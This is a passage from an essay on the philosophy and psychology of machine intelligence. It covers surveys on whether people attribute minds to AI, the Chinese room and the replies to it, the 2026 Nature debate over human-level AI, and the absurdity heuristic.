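*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) applies the same two dimensions to newer machines. In an online study, 975 participants rated 26 entities, some of which were AI systems. They rated the AI systems low on experience, and ChatGPT as no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock, which may well be right. They also placed the AI systems somewhere between inanimate objects and ants on agency. That is harder to defend, because computers had been planning better than the best human chess players for decades. Perhaps people think less of a machine's planning when it seems to have no feelings. Or perhaps they took the question to be about having plans of one's own, which would make the low ratings more reasonable.

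Better performance might not change these impressions much. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports experiments in which 3,455 participants imagined dealing with future AI systems that no one could distinguish from humans by behaviour, appearance or functioning. On average, they rated even the most advanced of these about as conscious as an ant, and far less conscious than a chimpanzee. The ratings rose if experts said the system was conscious, if the participant formed an emotional connection with it, if it had a physical body, or if it was an exact digital copy of a human brain. They rose most for an AI that had started as a human and changed gradually while keeping its memories. An intuitive dualist might say that the person's mind had stayed throughout the change. But someone who thinks that consciousness depends on how a brain is organised could give the same ratings, so the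 result does not show that Bloom is right. Individual ratings also varied widely, with many participants rating the advanced systems very low and many others rating them very high.

The impression that machines have no experiences can affect what people expect machines to be able to do. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no such majority among the researchers for any job or ability on the list. Someone who believes that a judge must have experiences, and that a machine can't have them, will conclude that no machine can do a judge's work. This inference has two steps, but it may feel like a single impression.

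The public appears less dismissive in the same survey than in the experiments. The public's median estimates were a 5% chance that some AI already had subjective experience, 30% that one would by 2034 and 60% by 2100. The researchers' medians were 1%, 25% and 70%. The public gave a higher chance that it would never happen, with a median of 25% against the researchers' 10%, but someone who found the idea absurd would give a much higher figure than 25%.

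Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin came closer to testing Turing's point about superiority. They had noticed that when people discussed AlphaGo's victories, the talk tended to turn to what AI couldn't yet do. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, describes how they studied this:

- They listed 20 human attributes and asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. For ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, the gap between humans and AI was small. For the other ten, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love, it was large.
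- About 800 other people then read an article, half of them about the AI revolution and half about trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human.
- Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than the tree readers did.

In another experiment, simply telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. The two psychologists wrote in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that they ran four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants in total, all before the release of ChatGPT.

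Participants in these experiments rated how essential each attribute is to being human, not whether a machine could ever have it, so this is only indirect evidence about the feeling of implausibility. The results fit Turing's suspicion that people who hear about clever machines look for other grounds on which humans are special. Santoro and Monin had also predicted that participants would downgrade the attributes that humans share with AI, as people protecting their pride might, but this didn't happen. Those who read about AI rated logic as highly as those who read about trees did.

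The list of distinctively human attributes also looks a lot like Turing's list of things that people said no machine would ever do. Humour, morality and love appear on both. Using words properly was on Turing's list, but by the time of these experiments people thought AI was nearly as capable as humans of using language.

### How many people see a mind in a chatbot

About 17% of US adults think some current AI systems are sentient, according to a November 2026 survey of 1,344 adults reported in the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). The figure was 18% in 2021, a difference well within the margin of error of about three points. Anthis and Ladak (2024) reported one in five for 2023. The share of people who saw AI as having emotions and feelings rose from 2021 to 2023, when the first popular chatbots appeared, and had returned to its 2021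 level by 2026.

This counts against Turing's explanation, at least on the understanding question. If people doubted that machines could feel only because the machines they knew were simple, four years of talking to chatbots should have changed many minds. It also casts doubt on the judgment of the 18% who saw sentience in the machines of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Most of the doubters and most of the 18% seem to have been responding to something other than what the machines could do.

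Other surveys give very different numbers. In the study described in the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?*, two-thirds of respondents thought that tools like ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness. The wording probably explains part of the gap, because someone can think a machine is slightly conscious and still say no when asked whether any AI is sentient. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) found that answers also depended on who was asked. They gave the same survey to a nationally representative sample and to people recruited through the website Prolific, and the results differed substantially. In four experiments with 2,702 participants, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) described an AI as sentient, autonomous, both or neither, and people saw more mind in it when the description called it sentient.

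Some respondents may not believe their own answers. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that a person can say that ChatGPT is conscious without believing it, and that researchers often treat saying and believing as the same. The same applies to people who say that machines obviously can't think.

### Seeing too much

People can also see a mind where there is almost nothing. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which he described in 1966, imitated a therapist by picking out keywords in what people typed and turning their own words into a question or a stock reply. People became attached to it even when they knew it was a program. Researchers now call this tendency the ELIZA effect. This doesn't mean ELIZA would have passed Turing's test, because the interrogator in that test knows that one of the two parties is a machine and is trying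 to find out which.

People make the same mistake about more capable programs. Rushing cites a well-known video of an AI system learning the computer game Breakout. According to the caption, the system "realizes" that the best tactic is to dig a tunnel through the wall. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that it had learned no such thing, because such systems often fail after minor changes to the game. Researchers also found that Go programs stronger than any human had failed to learn a basic feature of the game and would lose to an opponent who exploited this.

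Cases like these led some researchers to adopt the rule that Rushing criticises, that behaviour is no evidence of cognitive ability without a theoretical reason to expect it. In its crudest version, failures count against a machine but successes never count in its favour. Rushing points out that this violates probability theory. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a machine understands a story, and a 50% chance that it will pass a test on the story. If failing would lower the 20% to 10%, passing must raise it to 30%, because pass and fail are equally likely and the two updated probabilities must average 20%. Anyone who takes every mistake by a chatbot as proof that it understands nothing, and every correct answer as mimicry, breaks this rule.

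Rushing therefore examines a more careful version. Let H be the claim that the machine has the ability, E its success on the test, and A the presence of the theoretical feature, such as a connection between its words and the things they refer to. The version has four conditions:

1. P(H | E) = P(H). Success alone doesn't change the probability of the ability.
2. P(H | E, A) > P(H | A). If the feature is present, success raises the probability.
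3. P(H | not E, not A) < P(H | not A). If the feature is absent, failure lowers it.
4. P(H | E, A) > P(H | E). Among machines that succeed, having the feature makes the ability more likely.

Rushing proves that these conditions lead to the absurd result described earlier, P(A | not E) > P(A | E), under which a rubbish bin that doesn't answer questions would become a better candidate for grasping the meaning of words. The probability of the ability is a weighted average of two figures, one for machines with the feature and one for machines without it. Success raises both figures, by conditions 2 and 3, but the average stays the same, by condition 1. Success must therefore also give more weight to the lower figure, which by condition 4 is the one for machines without the feature.

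A natural fallback is that success counts, but only very slightly. If success raises the probability of the ability by one percentage point, Rushing shows that the gap between the probability after success and the probability after failure is one point divided by the chance of failure. With an even chance of failure, the gap is only two points, and in most cases this close to the original rule the absurd result returns. The gap can be large only if failure was very unlikely. A gap of 50 points requires a 2% chance of failure. Rushing rejects this option because it makes sophisticated behaviour commonplace. That objection was stronger when few machines could hold a conversation. Today nearly every chatbot can, so it is reasonable to learn little from one more fluent reply and a lot from a strange failure.

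Rushing proposes instead to weigh behaviour by what probably caused it. On this view, a consoling letter that a program writes by filling in a template is no evidence of understanding, because the template explains the letter. If no such explanation is available, the letter is stronger evidence. If a machine does something that a theory of cognition ruled out, the theory should lose some credibility too.

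### The debunking argument

Turing's explanations suggest an argument that the feeling of implausibility deserves little trust. He didn't set it out in steps, but it could run like this:

1. People find human-level AI implausible mainly because they have generalised from simple machines, want humans to be superior and overlook how much can follow from simple instructions.
2. These causes would produce the feeling whether or not human-level AI was possible.
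3. A feeling is no evidence for a claim if its causes would produce it whether or not the claim was true.
4. So the feeling is no evidence that human-level AI is impossible.

Premise 3 follows from Bayes' rule, since such a feeling has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Premise 1 is the least secure. Turing stated it only as a belief, and although the experiments on mind perception and human attributes are consistent with it, none of them showed that these causes produce anyone's disbelief in human-level AI. The premise is probably false of some people. An engineer who has spent thirty years watching AI projects fail may find human-level AI implausible because of what she knows about those projects, and the argument wouldn't apply to her.

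Premise 2 is easiest to accept for the wish to be superior, because people would have that wish whatever computers could do. It is nearly as easy to accept for the generalisation from simple machines, because looms and typewriters in 1950 would have looked much the same whether or not engineers could one day build a thinking machine. But if human-level AI were easy to build, someone might have built it already, so a world with only simple machines is slightly more likely if human-level AI is impossible. The argument should therefore conclude that the feeling is weak evidence, which is a little less than step 4 claims.

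Defenders of the feeling sometimes point out, correctly, that where a belief comes from doesn't settle whether it is true. A child in a village where everyone speaks English, who assumes without thinking that the new neighbours do too, will usually be correct. The debunking argument only takes away one reason for doubt. Even if the doubters are only frightened, it doesn't follow that human-level AI is possible or coming. Someone who gives human-level AI a 25% chance just because it feels implausible should return to the estimate she would have made without the feeling. If she gives it 25% because Landgrebe and Smith's argument about complex systems half persuades her, she can keep that estimate.

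Sceptics can also make the better objection that induction is a good method, since most of what anyone knows about machines comes from it. Turing didn't deny this, but he objected to the sample. A generalisation is unsafe when the cases behind it share a limitation that other cases might lack. He had identified one such limitation, small storage, which engineers were already removing.

But on one point the doubters' induction was more accurate than Turing's reasoning. Someone who merely felt in 1950 that no machine would talk like a person within fifty years was right. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would be able to fool an average interrogator at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questions. By the end of the century, computers had the storage he wanted. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the programs then entered for the Loebner Prize,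 an annual competition that used his test, came nowhere near that rate.

A feeling that comes from induction can be some evidence about timing if it changes as machines improve. If human-level AI were only a few years away, people would probably have already seen machines doing a wide range of intellectual work. So if someone's impressions respond to what she sees, and she still finds human-level AI implausible, that is a modest sign that it isn't near. By 2026 she will have seen a single chatbot translate a letter, write a program and explain a contract, and human-level AI should seem less implausible to her than it did before. If her feeling is exactly as strong as it was in 1990, it isn't responding to what machines can do, so it isn't evidence about timing.

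A third reply is that the debunking argument would discredit enthusiasts as well. Someone who grew up on films about talking robots, hopes that AI will cure diseases and has enjoyed long conversations with a chatbot might find human-level AI plausible whether or not it was possible. ELIZA's users show how little it takes to produce such an impression. Anyone who uses the debunking argument has to accept this, and should give the enthusiast's intuition no more weight than the doubter's. But the doubter's intuition doesn't become reliable because the enthusiast's is unreliable too. Arguments that don't depend on these intuitions are unaffected, whichever side they favour. If Turing was writing propaganda, readers should be careful with his account of his opponents' motives, but they have no reason to doubt that one computer can imitate another, because mathematicians can check the proof.

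## Thought experiments in which a machine seems not to understand

The debunking argument works best against people who know little about machines. But philosophers have described imaginary machines that perform as well as any person, and have fully explained how they work. Many readers still feel certain that nothing in these machines thinks. These readers can't be underrating the machines' performance, because the philosophers stipulate it.

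### A mill, a nation and a room

Gottfried Leibniz gives an early example in his *Monadology* of 1714. He imagines a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged in proportion until a visitor can walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing on other parts, and nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts, and not to a machine.

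The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, which quotes the passage, observes that we can imagine the same tour of a brain. A visitor walking between giant neurons would see squirts of chemicals and no experiences. This wouldn't have troubled Leibniz, who denied that anything made of parts could perceive. But the mill doesn't help someone who believes that brains think and computers can't, because the visitor would fail to find perceptions even in a brain that had them.

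Ned Block's 1978 example is about *functionalism*, the view that something is a pain because of its causal role, not because of what it is made of. Block imagined the population of China doing the work of neurons. Every citizen has a telephone and a list of numbers, and calls everyone on the list whenever the telephone rings. The lists make the calls follow the pattern of neurons firing in the brain of a person in pain. It seems obvious that the nation as a whole feels nothing, whatever its citizens may feel. If so, the right pattern of causes isn't enough for pain, and functionalism is false. In a similar Soviet short story from 1961, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium passing binary numbers to their neighbours, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

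The most famous case is the Chinese room. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) aimed it at programs from Yale that answered questions about stories. In one of his sample stories, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people say no, although they weren't told. The Yale programs could do the same using stored information about restaurants, and some researchers said the programs literally understood the stories.

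Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is alone in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which shapes to hand out in response to which other shapes. Without his knowing it, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions and the shapes he hands out answers. Searle supposes that the rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. It seems "quite obvious" to him that he would still not understand a word. He calls the view he is attacking *strong AI*: a computer with the right program literally has a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up his argument roughly as follows:

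1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby understanding Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle's room has an advantage over the mill and the nation because it has a person inside who can tell us whether there is any experience. In the other two cases, the reader has to guess from outside.

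### The systems reply

The most common objection, the *systems reply*, grants that the man in the room does not understand Chinese but holds that the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols.

Searle answers by having the man memorise everything, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The man is now the entire system, and he still doesn't know which squiggle means hamburger. Searle argues that the system therefore doesn't understand either, because everything in it is in him. He says he is embarrassed to give even this answer, because he finds it very implausible that a man and some bits of paper could together understand what the man doesn't.

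But something in the man might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. The philosopher Jack Copeland compares this to catching a cricket ball, which depends on parts of the brain solving equations that the catcher may know nothing about. David Cole imagines people outside asking the room ordinary questions, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers in Chinese would not give Searle's height or breakfast, and would seem to come from someone else with different memories and opinions. Cole argues that if running the program creates a mind that understands Chinese, that mind isn't Searle's. A supporter of AI can then give up premise 1 and claim only that running the program creates understanding, not that whoever runs it understands.

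The man in the Chinese room will honestly report that he sees meaningless squiggles and understands nothing, whether or not running the program creates a second mind that understands Chinese. His report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and by Bayes' rule it should not change the probability we assign to the program creating understanding.

Searle's better complaint is that the only reason to believe in this extra understanding is that the answers are good, and he and his critics disagree about whether good answers are enough. He adds that if having an input, an output and a program in between were enough, stomachs might understand things too, since we can describe digestion as information processing. These objections are a serious problem for anyone who claims that the room must understand, but his critics can defeat his argument by showing only that the room might understand.

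Some critics of Searle's Chinese room argument proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replied with a man who opens and closes valves in a huge set of water pipes whose connections stand for synapses. He thinks it absurd that the man and the pipes could together understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle is no longer relying on what the man would know, because the man only helps operate the pipes. He relies instead on the intuition that plumbing doesn't understand anything, which is the same kind of intuition Leibniz appealed to with his mill.

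### Can we trust the intuition?

Block was one of the first to object that Searle's argument depends on an intuition that certain things don't think. He argued that evidence can override such intuitions, and that we may have to change our concept of understanding to fit what we learn about machines. Block himself had invented the telephone nation, but that example is mainly about conscious feelings such as pain.

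Other critics tried to produce the same intuition about creatures that certainly think. Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious. The neurons would find it implausible that squirting chemicals at one another could produce a person who understood English. The psychologist Steven Pinker cites a science fiction story in which aliens can't believe that humans think, because human heads are full of meat. The aliens' intuition is unreliable, and our intuition about machines may be too.

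The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the Chinese room an "intuition pump", a story designed to draw a particular intuition out of the reader. One of his objections is that a man shuffling paper would answer so slowly that he would seem stupid. Dennett holds that a creature too slow to cope with its surroundings isn't intelligent in practice.

With a modern program, the delay would be enormous. Suppose the rule book is a language model containing a hundred billion numbers, and the man has to do one multiplication with each number to produce each word. At one multiplication a second, he would need about 3,000 years per word. People who picture the room usually imagine a man working through a thick book for an afternoon. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replies to Dennett that slowness doesn't rule out thought. He seems to be right, since the existence of a being that thought a thousand times faster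 than we do wouldn't prove that we don't understand our own languages. But the delay does make it less likely that readers are imagining the case accurately.

### The luminous room

In a later article, *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) set out his argument in steps. *Syntax* here means the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them, and *semantics* means what the symbols are about.

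1. Computer programs are syntactic.
2. Human minds have semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is enough for it.
4. So programs neither constitute minds nor are enough for them.

The same issue of *Scientific American* carried a reply by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, agree that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they think Searle has no right to step 3, which they say already does 90 percent of the work of the conclusion. They offer a parallel argument:

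1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor are enough for it.
4. So electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor are enough for it.

They ask us to imagine a critic making this argument soon after 1864, when James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic describes a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, the magnet sends out electromagnetic waves and should therefore produce light, but the room stays pitch-black. The critic concludes that making light just by moving forces around is inconceivable.

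The critic is wrong, because light is electromagnetic waves. The man is moving the magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to make visible light. At one stroke a second, each wave would be about 300,000 kilometres long, most of the distance to the moon, while visible waves are less than a thousandth of a millimetre long. Maxwell could have replied, correctly, that the room was full of a kind of light too feeble for human eyes, but the Churchlands expect that people in the 1860s would have laughed at him. Physicists had to settle the matter by finding out whether electromagnetic waves behave in every way as light does.

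The analogy doesn't prove that symbol manipulation can produce understanding, and the Churchlands allowed that step 3 may be true. They too doubted that the rule-following programs of their day would ever think, but their reason was that those programs were bad at tasks such as recognising objects. They expected more from networks modelled loosely on the brain, and today's language models are networks of roughly that kind. Searle thought such networks made no difference, because a man with a rule book could carry out their calculations too.

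### Failures of imagination

Churchland and Churchland accuse Searle of mistaking the limits of his imagination for limits on reality. Dennett similarly charges that philosophers mistake a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity. A person tries to picture understanding arising from symbol manipulation, fails, and concludes that it can't arise that way, when he has learned only that he can't picture it. In an exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books, Dennett said he had warned his readers that he was "coming after some of your most deeply cherished intuitions".

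The Churchlands list earlier failures of this kind. The philosopher George Berkeley found it unintelligible that compression waves in air could be sound. William Blake and Johann Wolfgang von Goethe found it inconceivable that small particles could be light. Even in the twentieth century some people could not imagine how lifeless matter, however organised, could be alive.

These examples show that intelligent people can find a true claim inconceivable. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because the Churchlands picked cases in which the doubters were wrong. Sometimes the doubters are right. For example, most people who think about it feel that there can't be a largest prime number, and there isn't one. But nobody has to rely on that feeling, because Euclid gave a proof.

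Searle believes he has something close to a proof as well. He says that his argument "has nothing to do with common sense" and that step 3 is a logical truth, so denying it should lead to inconsistency. To show this, he imagines getting bored in the room and treating the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game. A woman looking through the window decides they are predictions about the stock market. The shapes and the rules are the same in all three cases, so Searle concludes that they can't by themselves make the symbols mean one thing rather than another.

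If that is right, the argument doesn't depend on the man's feeling of not understanding, which only illustrates it. Someone who rejects the argument has to find a mistake in a premise and can't just call the intuition unreliable. Searle also says the Churchlands' analogy fails, because physicists could investigate how the physical effects of electromagnetic waves amount to light, while symbols considered purely as symbols have no physical effects to investigate. The hardware does have physical effects, but according to strong AI the hardware doesn't matter.

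Searle's critics reply that a computer is more than syntax, because a running program determines what causes what inside a physical machine. David Chalmers parodies Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. The parody is a little unfair to Searle, since a recipe specifies flour and butter, whereas a program can run on anything from silicon to beer cans. But it does show that even if symbols on paper have no meaning of their own, it doesn't follow that a machine organised by a program can't have any. A program that isn't tied to particular hardware can still require a particular causal organisation, and that organisation might be what matters for meaning.

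Many philosophers think that symbols get their meaning from causal connections to the things they stand for. On this view, the chess reading is hard to maintain if the symbols are in a robot that produces the symbol for "hamburger" when its camera is pointing at a hamburger. Searle answers that the camera only sends the man more symbols. It does, but even without the camera, we couldn't tell from the man's point of view whether the system understands.

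Another defence treats the intuition as knowledge of the concept of understanding. A competent speaker of English doesn't need an experiment to know that someone who has no idea what a sentence is about doesn't understand it. This resembles the rational intuition that Bealer defends, and people are often right about how their own words apply. Pinker largely accepts this account of what Searle is doing, but thinks it makes the argument less important. In his view, Searle is merely exploring facts about the English word "understand", and nothing scientific depends on them.

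Concepts can also change as people learn more. For centuries many people counted whales as fish, and a survey of their intuitions would have accurately recorded their concept but not how whales breathe. If "understand" refers to whatever happens in people when they grasp a sentence, scientists may find that the same thing happens in some machines, however odd that sounds at first. The intuition is more secure when applied to the man, who plainly doesn't know what the symbols mean, than to everything the program might create.

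### Jefferson's sonnet

Turing had faced a related objection thirty years before Searle's article. In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and "not only write it but know that it had written it". He also denied that a machine could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused. He said it could at most signal such feelings artificially, which he called an easy contrivance.

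Turing replied that, in its most extreme form, this view implies that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. This is *solipsism*, the position of someone who is certain only that their own mind exists. Turing admitted that it might be the most logical view, but thought it made communication difficult. He noted that people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

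Turing also proposed a better test than the sonnet, an oral examination like those teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it by rote. His imaginary examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner points out that "a winter's day" would, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner brings up Mr Pickwick and Christmas, the machine explains that a winter's day means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. Turing doubted that Jefferson would describe a machine that could keep answering like this as "an easy contrivance".

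Turing's reply works against someone who demands certainty about machines but not about people. It works less well against someone who has a reason for treating them differently, such as the one Maudlin gives in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but a glance is no longer enough once she knows that people make imitation fruit. Similarly, an answer that would be good evidence of intelligence in a person may be weaker evidence in a machine whose builders trained it to produce such answers. The answer can still be some evidence, though, and examining the machine more closely could provide more, just as the shopper could learn more by cutting the fruit open.

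Searle responds to the comparison with other people by saying that his question is what we attribute to them when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He thinks the room proves that we attribute more than computation with the right output. The man in the room would pass Turing's examination without understanding any of it, so the examination can't settle a dispute with someone who accepts Searle's argument.

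In Turing's 1950 example, the witness declined to write a sonnet and said that it never could write poetry. Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now writes sonnets on demand and that language models have passed Turing's test by many measures, but it expresses doubt that this makes them intelligent.

Asking a chatbot whether it understands doesn't help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT answered yes when asked whether it understood English words. When asked about Searle's argument, it answered that the argument applied to it and that it didn't truly understand meaning. It was trained on texts in which people defend both positions, so it could probably have produced either answer whether or not it understood anything.

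### What the cases leave open

All these stories start with a machine that performs successfully. Leibniz supposes that his machine behaves as if it thinks, Block's citizens reproduce the whole pattern of a brain in pain, and the answers from Searle's room are as good as a native speaker's. Because the room already succeeds in the story, the feeling that it doesn't understand can't be evidence that nobody could build such a machine.

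Searle supposed that such a program existed only for the sake of argument, so his story isn't evidence for human-level AI either. As late as 2001, the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the thought experiment because a program that could pass Turing's test in Chinese was so far beyond the technology of the time that it was science fiction. That objection is weaker now, but Searle's argument never depended on when such a program would be written.

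Searle also criticised people who grant that computers can handle numbers but name some human speciality that they will never manage, such as falling in love or having a sense of humour. He agreed with AI researchers that such people change the standard whenever machines meet it. In his view, a computer understands nothing, whether it is doing arithmetic or printing "I love you". Someone who accepts this can't argue that machines will fail at law or medicine because they lack understanding, since the Chinese room is supposed to perform perfectly without any.

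Searle's conclusion about understanding is also narrower than many people assume. He denied only that running a program is enough by itself for understanding. He wrote that he had not tried to prove that a computer cannot think, and he regarded it as an open question whether people could build thinking systems out of other materials. He considered it scientifically out of the question that ordinary computers give off consciousness as they give off heat, but he said the Chinese room wasn't meant to refute that idea.

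### The exchange over *Nature*'s article

In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in *Nature* that human-level AI had already arrived (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They require breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each. They consider intelligence a "functional property", which things made of different materials can share.

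They weigh three levels of evidence, which Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, summarises. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, including gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. They judged that the leading language models had already reached the first two. In passages that Daily Nous quotes, they argue that we infer other people's understanding from their behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and that we should treat machines in the same way.

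The philosopher Edward Feser replied within days in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026). He objects first that the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are simply those that require intelligence. He also argues that it is too broad to prove that a machine is really intelligent, because a good imitation would satisfy it too, just as pyrite would pass for gold if a miner defined gold as a yellow metal. Finally, he thinks the definition confuses intelligence with its results, such as skill in mathematics or science. For Feser, intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

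The two sides disagree little about what machines can do. Feser mentions that users can trip AI programs up, but adds that fixing such errors would only make the imitation more convincing. His argument doesn't depend on machines failing at any task. When a commenter on his post asked whether there was any specific behaviour he thought computers would never manage, another replied that this missed the point, because no performance, however impressive, would amount to thinking.

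Other critics did dispute the evidence. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that benchmarks measure specific abilities under controlled conditions, so doing well on them doesn't establish general intelligence. More data can help resolve a dispute like this. Epoch AI found that none of six models reached the standard it expects of an employee, which supports Marcus's position, although the open problems in mathematics that AI systems settled later in 2026 are evidence against it.

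Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "intelligence". Chen and colleagues use it for a level of performance, while Feser uses it for something he thinks a machine could lack at any level of performance, so both can be right in their own sense. Feser's complaint about the miner is fair if the question is whether machines understand, because a definition based on tasks can't show that they do. The complaint doesn't count against the claim that machines perform almost all cognitive tasks. The task-based definition has its own problems. Daniel Story pointed out in a comment at Daily Nous that the definition takes humans as the standard, yet when critics say that some human tasks involve controlling a body, Chen and colleagues call this an anthropocentric bias.

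Agreeing on a vocabulary wouldn't end the dispute, because the two sides also disagree about whether good performance is evidence of understanding. Feser thinks we already know that a computer's performance isn't, and he compares AI to stage magic. Penn and Teller's illusions will never be real magic, however good they become, because sleight of hand isn't the kind of method that could produce it. Likewise, he says, computer programs respond only to the physical form of symbols, not to their meaning. He presents this as a simple conceptual point about how computers work, not as the best explanation of the evidence.

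But people who set out to imitate something sometimes produce the real thing. Chemists looking for a substitute for vanilla pods made vanillin, the molecule that gives the pods most of their flavour. We can be sure that magicians aren't doing real magic because we know roughly what it would require and that sleight of hand doesn't provide it. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what in a brain produces understanding. To rule out understanding in a computer, Feser needs Searle's claim that syntax isn't enough for semantics, which the Churchlands rejected.

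Maudlin makes a stronger case against relying on performance alone. He argues that a large enough look-up table could in principle contain a suitable reply to every possible conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. The table would have to be larger than the visible universe, but the example shows that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being that big, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. A model small enough to fit in a data centre can't have stored a reply to every conversation, so it must produce its answers some other way, and we can't tell from the look-up table example whether that way involves understanding.

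## The absurdity heuristic and its critics

The *absurdity heuristic* is the rule of thumb that the more absurd a claim sounds, the less likely it is to be true. It is easier to test on predictions about technology than on whether the Chinese room understands Chinese, because after enough years people can see which predictions came true, including some that sounded absurd when they were new. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, argues that the rule is usually sound but has been a very poor guide to the future.

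Yudkowsky describes the absurdity heuristic as the mirror image of the *representativeness heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. People who hear about a shy, tidy man tend to guess that he is a librarian, although there are far more farmers. With the absurdity heuristic, people judge something unlikely because it doesn't resemble a typical case. His examples are an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, dead people coming back to life and machines thinking. Disbelief has served people well in the first three cases, and someone who judges only by how a claim sounds has no reason to treat machines differently.

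Yudkowsky also suspects that people react more strongly to absurdity when it would ruin a plan or suggests that someone is trying to cheat them. A man who says he saw a little blue man in the street is merely odd, but you will probably be sharper with him if he says the little blue man will bring you a pot of gold in exchange for your wallet. Yudkowsky had in mind forecasts about future technology, which he thought met unusually violent objections. Some suspicion of these forecasts makes sense, since the people who make them are often asking for money.

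### When the rule misleads

A heuristic can be useful and still mislead in predictable circumstances. Yudkowsky lists three:

1. *People know the underlying laws.* Someone who can calculate how fast a helium balloon will rise should trust the calculation, however strange it is for an object to fall upward.
2. *People have other abstract information that should count for more.* Yudkowsky's example is research that found no benefit to health from extra spending on medicine. The finding is disputed, but someone who rejects it only because medicine obviously cures people is ignoring the evidence.
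3. *Surface patterns don't last over the period in question.* For most of history a message travelled no faster than a horse or a ship, and then the telegraph arrived. Yudkowsky thinks that surface rules like this one are unstable over fifty years, so the future usually looks absurd in advance.

Human-level AI fits the last of these best. The rule that each machine does one narrow job was sound in 1950 but is plainly false in 2026. METR's measurements of the tasks that AI can complete are the kind of abstract information Yudkowsky had in mind, and someone who dismisses them because thinking machines seem absurd is making the mistake he describes. But nobody has a calculation for human-level AI like the one for the balloon. Turing's point that one computer can imitate many other machines removes one reason for finding human-level AI absurd, but it doesn't show what such AI would cost or when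 it would arrive.

Yudkowsky thinks some things can't happen. As far as he knows, none of the twentieth-century events that would have sounded absurd in the nineteenth violated the conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. A reader replied that nuclear reactions do violate the 1850 version of the law, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy. Another reader asked which features of the world stay stable over which intervals, and thought there was too little research to support such a strong statement about fifty years. The second objection seems more serious, because knowing that some patterns will break is not much use unless we can tell which ones.

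### The prosecution of Lee de Forest

Yudkowsky's historical example is Lee de Forest, the American inventor of an early vacuum tube. In 1913 prosecutors accused him of fraud over the sale of shares in his Radio Telephone Company. He had said that the human voice could be sent across the Atlantic "before many years", and the prosecutors called such statements "absurd and deliberately misleading". Two years later, engineers sent speech from Arlington, Virginia, to Paris.

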